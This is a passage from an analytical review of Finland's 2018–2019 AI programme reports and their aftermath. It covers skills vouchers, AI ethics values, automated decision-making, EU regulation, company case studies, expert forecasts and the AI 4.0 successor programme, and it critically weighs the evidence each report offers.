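| Who can use it | Everyone of working age | Long-term unemployed people aged 25 and over | Recent upper secondary graduates without a higher education place |
| Who pays | State, employers and employees | State | State |
| Who chooses the training | The account holder | The employment authority, in agreement with the jobseeker | The voucher holder |
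| Outcome | Not introduced | Approved in October 2026 | In use as a trial since August 2026 |

The skills voucher has a budget of €19.7 million, and Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö hopes to reach 10,000 to 20,000 people, or 7% to 13% of the 148,164 who met the definition at the end of May 2026. That is €985 to €1,970 per person. The group gave no price for its proposal, but as a rough indication, spending the same amount per person on a million people would cost about €1 billion to €2 billion.

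A 2022 evaluation cited in the memo found that vocational labour market training raised participants' employment by 5 to 10 percentage points and their annual pay by about €2,500. The effects usually take a year or two to appear and depend on jobs being available. In 2021, 49% of people who finished labour market training had a job two months later, but in 2025 only 25% had one after three months. The ministry attributes much of the decline to the weak economy and expects the voucher to have a modest effect on employment.

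In the consultation, the staffing industry association Henkilöstöala HELA (2026) supported the voucher and was especially pleased that it could pay for private guidance and coaching. The teachers' union OAJ (2026) asked for clear and transparent criteria for awarding it. Such criteria matter more for the voucher than they would have for the account, because an official decides who gets the service.

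### Three values for AI at work

Tuomo Alasoini, Antti Koivula and Leila Kurki prepared the ethics chapter of the 2018 report. They took three values that often appeared in reports on AI and asked what each would require in Finnish workplaces.

Transparency means that employees know what data their employer collects and why, and what the algorithms behind decisions are meant to achieve. The three authors held that an employee who is refused a promotion has the same claim to know the grounds whether a manager, an algorithm or both made the decision. Transparency also requires traceability, the ability to check afterwards whether the data were correct and how the system reached its result. Without it, an employee cannot challenge an error, and a court will struggle to establish who is liable.

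The report used "responsibility" to mean that AI must not endanger anyone's health, safety or privacy, or reinforce existing inequalities. It said a more diverse group of developers would help.

The authors wanted broad societal benefit to guide all public support for AI, meaning that all parts of society should gain from the technology, if necessary through income transfers. They also applied this value to job design. When software takes over some of an employee's tasks, the employer can combine the rest into a more varied job or split them into monotonous fragments. The technology does not determine which happens, so the authors wanted workplaces and society to discuss it.

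### When a machine may decide alone

The results of deep neural networks are difficult to trace, because even their developers often cannot say why a network produced a particular result. The chapter partly addresses this by separating predictions from decisions. A machine may provide a prediction for a person to consider, or it may make the decision itself and set an action in motion. The more an activity affects safety, and the harder a decision is to trace, the stricter the requirements should be for letting the machine decide alone. Final legal and moral responsibility always lies with a human.

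A program that orders printer paper according to written rules would easily clear the bar, since an error does little harm and anyone can find its cause. A neural network that sets insulin doses would face a very high bar and would normally only advise a doctor. Emergency braking in a car is harder to place. It is critical to safety and may be hard to trace, but a driver asked to approve it would respond too late. The rule could still allow automatic braking, since extensive testing might clear even a high bar. But the authors did not say how much testing would be enough, or whether a good safety record could make up for poor traceability.

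Human responsibility can also become a formality. An official who has to approve 200 automated recommendations in a 7.5-hour day has just over two minutes for each, and will probably accept most of them unread, then take the blame for decisions the software in effect made. The principle only protects people if the person responsible has the time, information and authority to overrule the machine. The chapter doesn't spell out these conditions or divide liability between the developer, the employer and the user.

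### What the state owes people who lose their jobs

The chapter's most unusual argument concerns compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI. It treats job losses from new technology as normal in a market economy, and even desirable to some extent. But it argues that the state takes on a special responsibility when it deliberately promotes AI with public money. The people who lose their jobs have helped pay for this through their taxes, so leaving them without special support would be unjust.

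This is hard to apply as a rule about who gets help. Suppose one bookkeeper loses a job to software from a Finnish company with a state grant, and another loses one to American software that the Finnish state never supported. Both have paid the same taxes and need the same help, but only the first would have a special claim to it. In most cases nobody could establish whether a job was lost to subsidised AI, ordinary competition or a recession.

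The argument works better as a reason to help everyone who loses work. If the state expects the whole country to gain from AI, it can use part of the gain to support displaced workers without investigating why each one lost their job. The 2026 voucher avoids that investigation, since anyone who has been unemployed long enough may qualify. But it makes people wait a year, and a duty to those who lose their jobs would seem to call for help much sooner. The steering group did not repeat the argument in key action 9 or 10.

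### Recommendations on ethics

The 2018 group made six main recommendations on ethics:

- Build Finland's AI strategy on trust and community, without monopolistic or state-led practices, and set up a parliamentary group to monitor the ethics of AI and help create rules on liability.
- Define ethical rules separately for each field, starting with pilots in health care, and have the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health test ethical AI in its own field.
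- Bring together companies that sell to other companies to write rules for their kind of business, because existing models drew too heavily on social media.
- Promote diversity among developers and help ordinary citizens take part in the debate.
- Impose obligations on online platforms, for example to report earnings to the tax authorities, and ban parts of an algorithm that distort competition or treat workers unreasonably.
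- Experiment more, and in many cases wait to change regulation until there is experience of the technology.

Koivula worked at the institute that was to run the occupational health trial, and Alasoini had moved there shortly before the report came out. Both knew the field well, but they were also recommending work for their own employer.

The chapter's case for waiting is that new technologies often have unexpected effects, so early rules may address the wrong problem. But companies may have built their business around a harmful practice by the time the harm is clear, which makes it expensive to stop. The chapter itself warned that decisions made now could shape society far into the future. In its defence, it said only that waiting was often sensible, and that small trials would provide experience before a technology became widespread. This defence is convincing for an office tool, but less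 so for a system that decides on social benefits, where even a trial can cost someone their income.

### The ethics challenge to companies

An ethics sub-group under Meeri Haataja continued this work and gave companies a larger part in it. In October 2018 it launched an AI ethics challenge, which invited companies to write their own ethical principles and gave them material to start from. Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme counted 66 companies that had committed to it. When the sub-group surveyed them a little over three months later, every company that replied had begun to write principles, and many also planned to apply them abroad.

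The survey is weak evidence that AI became more ethical. The companies had volunteered and reported on themselves, and the published account omits how many replied. A company can also write principles without changing any product. The survey does show that the challenge got some companies started within months, which legislation could hardly have done. It would have been useful to ask the companies later whether they had redesigned or abandoned any system because of their principles.

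Key action 10, on trust-based and human-centred AI, took the same approach. It called for self-regulation, with industry associations taking more responsibility for supervising it, although an association depends on the companies it would have to criticise. The steering group also expected citizens to bear some of the responsibility for assessing AI, though a jobseeker can hardly examine the software that rejected their application. Its answer was better education and access to information, particularly about public services.

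The recommendations under key action 10 replace the parliamentary monitoring group with a national council on the ethics of technology, proposed by the ethics sub-group. The council would promote AI in a way that "boosts Finland's competitiveness in the long run" and respects human rights. It would have had to judge AI while also promoting it, whereas members of parliament could have questioned the government's AI policy from outside. It is unclear whether Finland set up either body.

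The steering group's view of regulation had also changed since 2018. It now argued that uncertainty about how to apply the law was slowing the use of AI in Finland, and that clear rules for each sector would build trust and help companies grow.

### The rules that followed

Binding rules have come mostly from the EU. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages, sets requirements for high-risk systems before they reach the market, whereas the 2018 group preferred to wait for experience before regulating. The Act's requirements are otherwise close to the group's values. High-risk systems must keep records and allow human oversight, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A Finnish law that took effect in January 2026 gives existing national authorities the power to enforce the Act.

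The AI Act has a Finnish connection, though not through the two reports. Its preamble refers to the ethics guidelines published in 2019 by the European Commission's expert group on AI, which Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired while leading the AI Programme.

Since 2023 the EU has also required platforms to report what people earn through them to the tax authorities, as the Soininvaara group had suggested. A 2024 directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

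Finland went further than the group had proposed in one area, automated decisions by public authorities. Since May 2023, authorities have been allowed to automate decisions about individuals only with rules that people have written in advance, so a system that learns its own rules from data cannot make such a decision alone.

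## Results, company cases and expert interviews in the 2019 report

Most of the binding rules on AI came from the EU, but the AI Programme itself was responsible for getting Finnish companies and public agencies to use the technology. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's 2019 report presents three kinds of evidence on how this went: the steering group's account of its results, eight cases of AI in use, and interviews with nine experts. It contains no estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

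### What the programme did

The steering group listed actions, lessons and recommendations under each key action. It said that it had included work already going on independently of the programme to give an overall picture of AI in Finland. The list is useful for that purpose, but its length does not measure the programme's success. Under key action 4, on expertise, the list includes *Elements of AI*, an online course by the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor. More than 100,000 people took the course within a few months, though the steering group did not report how many finished it. Under key action 11, on security, most entries are other public bodies' projects.

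The programme helped companies mainly through "ecosystems", its word for groups of companies, research bodies and public agencies that develop something together. It admitted 15 of them, in fields such as health care, energy and autonomous shipping, with people from more than 100 organisations. Members shared solutions and received expert advice and help with funding applications. They found that problems with data and reliability were much the same in every industry, which is a good reason to learn from each other. But the programme had deliberately chosen companies that were already making progress with AI. The steering group described Finnish business as a small group of forerunners and many companies taking their first steps.

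The 2019 report found that public hospitals can be at a disadvantage when they help develop AI tools. Doctors who work on a tool spend time away from patients, and hospitals are judged on patient work. Once the tool is ready, procurement law may require the hospital to invite competing bids, and the hospital may end up paying for a product it helped create. The steering group recommended reviewing the law.

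Many companies ran small AI experiments but struggled to put them into everyday use. The industry association Technology Industries of Finland started Finland's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator in August 2018. The accelerator took on groups of companies for six months at a time. The first group, which included the telecoms company Elisa and the retailer S Group, worked on Finnish-language speech technology. The steering group acknowledged that the accelerator could not meet the needs of the whole business sector.

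The programme's best-known lesson came from a survey by the accelerator, which found that companies lacked business understanding and specialists more than technology. The steering group did not report how many companies answered. The survey fed into the AI index, a self-assessment tool that rates a company's data, technology, expertise and other capabilities on four levels. Its developers tested it on nine companies, including Nokia and the lift maker KONE, chosen because they were known to be advanced. Companies like these already have good data and computers, so they would naturally name other problems. A small subcontractor that keeps its machine readings on paper may lack the technology too. Elsewhere, the steering group listed poor data and limited technical resources among the obstacles for companies that were wary of AI.

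In a 2018 survey of small and medium-sized enterprises, about 8% were using or testing AI and another 24% were looking into it. The shares were twice as high among companies strongly focused on growth. These figures provide a baseline, but without an earlier survey for comparison, they don't show whether AI use had increased.

Key action 2, on data, includes a more troubling experiment. The city of Espoo and the IT company Tieto combined the records of 520,000 people who had used the city's services between 2002 and 2016. They built a model that used 280 factors to predict who would become a client of child protection services within five years. The steering group called the results encouraging but gave no error rate. For example, if 200 of 10,000 children were to become clients, a model that flagged 80% of them and 10% of the rest would flag 160 children correctly and 980 wrongly. About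 six in seven of the flagged children would be flagged by mistake. Whether such a model helps depends on these numbers, and on whether a flagged family is offered help or investigated.

The evidence for key actions 7 and 8, on cooperation and on making Finland a forerunner, consists mostly of meetings and positions. Finland hosted a European ministerial conference on AI in October 2018, with political leaders from 22 countries, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä chaired the European Commission's expert group. Both brought Finland attention and some influence over EU policy, but neither shows that Finnish companies were applying AI well.

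### How much money there was

Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency, gave €34 million to 115 projects in its AI and platform economy programme in 2018, an average of about €296,000 each. The programme was the agency's largest that year and had €100 million to allocate over four years. The Academy of Finland, which funds research, granted another €17.8 million for work related to AI. The Academy's figure covers every project with a term such as "machine learning" in its keywords or abstract, so it includes research that only uses AI as a tool.

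The steering group wrote that any Finnish investment is small on a global scale, and that Finland's investments were also fragmented and hard to combine into long-term efforts. According to the report, in early 2019 a single American investor put €175 million into RELEX Solutions, a Helsinki company whose software helps shops manage their stock, which was five times what Business Finland's AI programme had given to all its projects in 2018. The steering group proposed concentrating money on strategically chosen areas, but in its recommendations on investment it named neither the areas nor an amount.

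### Eight cases of AI in use

The cases range from KONE, with a turnover of €9.1 billion, to Teqmine Analytics, which had three employees.

| Case | What the AI did | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| KONE | Predicted faults in lifts and escalators | 25% fewer service requests from one hospital |
| Cargotec | Forecast the fuel and electricity use of port machinery | Compensation for customers if consumption exceeded a guaranteed level |
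| ultimate.ai | Suggested replies to customer service staff | Large customers, including Zalando and Finnair |
| Teqmine Analytics | Compared new ideas with about 25 million patents | Faster decisions, without figures |
| K-Group | Suggested recipes and shopping lists | None given |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | Entered notifications in a register | Smaller backlog and fewer errors, without figures |
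| Neuro Event Labs | Detected epileptic seizures on video | Use in several Finnish university hospitals since 2017 |
| Avaintec | Analysed patient data and records of who had viewed them | Less manual work, without figures |

In KONE's case, sensors on a lift send data to an AI system, which learns what tends to precede a fault, so that a mechanic can come before the lift breaks down. One hospital that used this service sent KONE 25% fewer service requests in 2018 than in 2017, the clearest figure in the company cases. The steering group concluded that the service had substantially reduced malfunctions.

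The number does not support that conclusion, because if the lifts report their own faults, staff have less reason to call KONE even if the lifts break down as often as before. The hospital may also have had an unusually bad 2017, or KONE may have picked its most successful customer. A fair test would be to connect a random half of a large group of similar lifts and compare breakdowns and time out of service in the two halves over a year or more.

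The Financial Supervisory Authority, which oversees banks and insurers, started with ordinary automation. Its first robot, from spring 2018, opened emails about investment services offered by European companies, read the attachments and entered the details in a register. Notifications about funds varied too much for fixed instructions, so the authority added an AI program that could recognise different kinds of document and find the relevant information anywhere in the text, in Finnish, Swedish or English.

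Most of the extra work arose because other European supervisors did not fully follow the agreed procedures for notifications. The authority also had to decide which systems a robot could enter. It let staff check the robot's work and had the robot send emails under its own name, so that recipients knew a robot had sent them. But the AI version had come into use only in February 2019, shortly before the programme ended, and the authority had not yet decided what to do after the trial. The claim of fewer errors would be more convincing with a count of errors before and after.

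Cargotec offered customers better evidence than either, because it promised to pay them if its machines used more fuel than its algorithm had forecast. Such a promise gives a company a reason to forecast accurately, although it can also protect itself by guaranteeing a fuel level higher than it expects.

All eight cases are successes or promising trials. None is an experiment that a company abandoned, although the steering group had written that Finnish companies struggled to move from experiments to everyday use. An abandoned experiment could have taught other companies more than another success. The choice of companies was also not independent. Mika Vehviläinen of Cargotec chaired the programme's sub-group on expertise and innovations, which had a member from KONE, and an employee of K-Group's parent company, Kesko, sat on the ethics sub-group. The cases show that AI was doing useful work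 in Finland by 2019, but not how common this was or how much it was worth. The three start-ups, ultimate.ai, Teqmine Analytics and Neuro Event Labs, had a combined turnover of about €1 million.

### Nine experts and their advice

The experts came from universities and companies in Europe, North America and Japan, and included Doina Precup of DeepMind and Jim Spohrer of IBM. They made five recommendations to Finland:

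- Keep AI specialists in the country and attract more.
- Invest in AI for companies that sell to other companies.
- Find an approach that respects democracy and freedom but still lets businesses and public services benefit.
- Remember that AI is only a tool for new business models and better services, and that users have to accept it.
- Let data move freely within and between companies and public services where possible.

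Samuel Kaski, Heikki Ailisto and Arho Suominen conducted the interviews and wrote the summary. Kaski directed the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) and sat on the steering group. Ailisto and Suominen worked at VTT, whose head was also on the steering group. One of the nine experts, Harri Valpola of the Finnish company Curious AI, belonged to a sub-group, and another worked for Tieto. VTT lists the chapter, *International AI experts* (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2019), as a professional publication, not as scientific research.

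These ties matter most where the chapter praises Finnish strengths. It recommends investing in unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns without labelled examples, and says FCAI has a major role in Finland's success. The advice may have been sound, but it also favoured the interviewer's own centre. The summary usually attributes views to "the experts", so readers cannot tell how many of them held each one. It does not quote Precup or Masashi Sugiyama, who led a Japanese research centre.

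The panel thought trust was a more practical goal than transparency. According to the chapter, few people understand how a mobile network carries a call between continents, but they trust the network and the companies that run it. The comparison is incomplete, because people notice at once when a call fails, whereas someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn of the mistake. Trust in such a system therefore depends on somebody being able to check it. The steering group took this view in other chapters, writing under key action 6 that building trust requires transparency. Under key action 11, it called for new tools to audit AI systems, which can fail by themselves or because somebody has tampered with their data.

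### What the experts expected of AI

The panel followed John Launchbury of DARPA, the American defence research agency, in dividing the history of AI into three waves. In the first wave, people wrote rules for machines to follow. In the second, machines learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The panel expected a third wave in the 2020s that would combine unsupervised learning with older methods such as logic and search. Finnish researchers had long worked on unsupervised learning, and Finnish industry often had little labelled data. The steering group therefore hoped that Finland could lead in "small data", meaning AI that learns from few examples.

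The panel was right about unsupervised learning, since today's large language models first learn by predicting unlabelled text. But this takes far more data and computing power than earlier methods did, and that need favoured the companies Finland had hoped to avoid competing with. A company with little data can now give a ready-made model a few examples and often get a good result. Finnish industry thus got much of what it had needed small-data methods for, but mainly by using foreign models. The expected return to logic has been partial. Models now write programs and use proof checkers, but a neural network still does most of the reasoning.

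The panel thought that in 20 to 50 years AI might match or exceed people at most tasks. Paid work could then become less common, and governments would need new sources of tax revenue. The appendix to the 2018 report (Koski and Husso) gave a more sceptical view, that general AI close to the human level was not in sight "even in the medium term", a period the appendix did not define. It described AI systems as collections of specialised parts. These systems could easily make quick, reflex-like decisions if there were enough examples, but finding a new solution to a known problem was especially hard for them.

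That last judgement no longer holds. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had found, without human input, the core of a faster method for a logic problem that computer scientists had studied for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by METR (2026), which tests AI models, reported that the best public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. A single model can also translate, write software and interpret images, which the appendix did not predict.

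AI has still not matched people at most tasks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models work from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The appendix's predictions about physical work have also been more accurate. According to the appendix, varied manual jobs such as carpentry would stay out of reach in the medium term, but a breakthrough in driving was possible within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

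The panel's range of 20 to 50 years means 2039 to 2069. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress than many colleagues, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. A cautious forecast today is therefore close to the earliest date the panel considered. This weakens the report's plans more than its description of AI at the time, because the steering group treated the loss of most paid work as a problem for a later generation.

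### AuroraAI, Vake and the monitoring group

Three of the steering group's plans depended on later governments. AuroraAI, the main part of key action 6, was to reorganise public services around events in people's lives. For example, a student who moves to another city may need a flat, a housing allowance and a new health centre, which different organisations handle. AuroraAI was to link their services so that the student would get suitable suggestions together, ideally before asking.

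The Ministry of Finance spent about €1 million on preparation in 2018 and built a first trial version of the network. It tested the idea on three situations: moving to study, finding a place in working life, and the wellbeing of parents and children when family relationships change. It also found that the law made it very difficult to combine personal data from different authorities. The EU's data protection rules give people the right to move data they have supplied by consent or under a contract, but this right does not cover most data that authorities are legally required to hold. The steering group wanted a restricted trial environment in which volunteers could share such data while officials worked out what legislation to change.

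The ministry ran AuroraAI as a full programme from 2020 to the end of 2022, but it did not produce the seamless national network. The legal obstacle had been a warning sign from the beginning, because the service needed data on a person's whole situation, while each authority could normally use data only for its own task.

Vake, a state-owned development company, planned to invest up to €100 million a year in AI if it found suitable projects. This was almost three times what Business Finland's AI programme had given out in 2018. It was the largest sum in the 2019 report, but it never became an AI programme because in 2020 Sanna Marin's government turned Vake into the Climate Fund, which concentrated on cutting emissions.

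The steering group also wanted a group from the public and private sectors to monitor whether Finland achieved the programme's objectives. It is unclear whether this group ever met. No full outside evaluation of the programme's effects is known. The 2019 report cites a comparison of national strategies by the Canadian research institute CIFAR, but it covered governments' plans rather than their results.

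### What the AI 4.0 programme changed

The successor programme that Lintilä launched in 2020 kept the same basic method, with a business leader as chair, a broad network of participants, learning between companies, and the aim of making Finland a frontrunner. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2022), it concentrated on small and medium-sized manufacturers and tied AI to the "twin transition", the simultaneous shift to digital technology and a greener economy. It gave much more weight to microelectronics, quantum technology and supercomputers. It covered work and ethics, which each had a key action in 2019, only through short training modules and general commitments.

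The narrower focus was a suitable response to the weakness the first programme had found. Under one of the 11 measures, "digital agents" would visit small manufacturers, assess what they needed and direct them to suitable services. It makes sense to send agents to these companies, because a company that does not know what AI could do for it is unlikely to join an ecosystem or apply for a grant.

AI 4.0 also set indicators, which the 2017 strategy had lacked, but many are hard to use. Public and private research spending on key technologies was to grow by an average of 30% a year. Growth at that rate from 2022 to 2030 would multiply spending by eight, and the programme had not yet established how much Finland was spending. Another indicator was how often EU reports mentioned Finland. Others were international rankings, in which a country can improve and still fall if its rivals improve faster.

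The programme ended by asking others to make sure that its recommendations were carried out, much as its predecessor had in 2019. It proposed a roundtable of companies, unions, researchers and ministries, with its own secretariat, to keep the plan moving after the programme closed. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland warned that the measures of this and other programmes could otherwise remain unconnected.

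### The vision for 2025

The 2019 report ends by describing Finland in 2025 as a competitive country that attracts talent and has "the most relevantly educated" people and well-informed, independent citizens. The description includes no numerical targets, but some of its claims are specific enough to check.

The aim was for companies in every sector to use AI extensively. In Eurostat's survey for 2025, about 38% of Finnish enterprises with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 20% in the EU as a whole, and only Denmark had a higher share. Finland is among Europe's leaders in applying AI, as Lintilä wanted, although most of its companies still do not use it. The 8% figure from 2018 is not directly comparable, because that survey covered small and medium-sized enterprises and used a different question. Finland already ranked third in the EU in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI much easier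 to adopt. Its high level of digital skills probably explains more of this than a two-year programme does.

Finland's record on talent and investment is mixed. In 2022 it ranked seventh in a general index of how well countries compete for talent, but 13th for AI talent in the Global AI Index, short of the exceptional position the steering group had imagined. Foreign buyers have shown that Finnish AI companies can be valuable. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI of Helsinki for about $665 million, and the American software company Zendesk bought ultimate.ai. Such sales bring money and experience into Finland but move control of the companies abroad.

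The steering group's predictions about consumers were its least accurate. It expected people to prefer services that gave them control over their own data to those of the global internet companies, and strong new Finnish businesses to grow as a result. Instead, Finns, like other Europeans, took up American chatbots in large numbers. The group also expected lifelong learning to be a reality by 2025, with individuals, employers and the state sharing the cost, but by then the government had abolished the adult education allowance and had not introduced the skills account.
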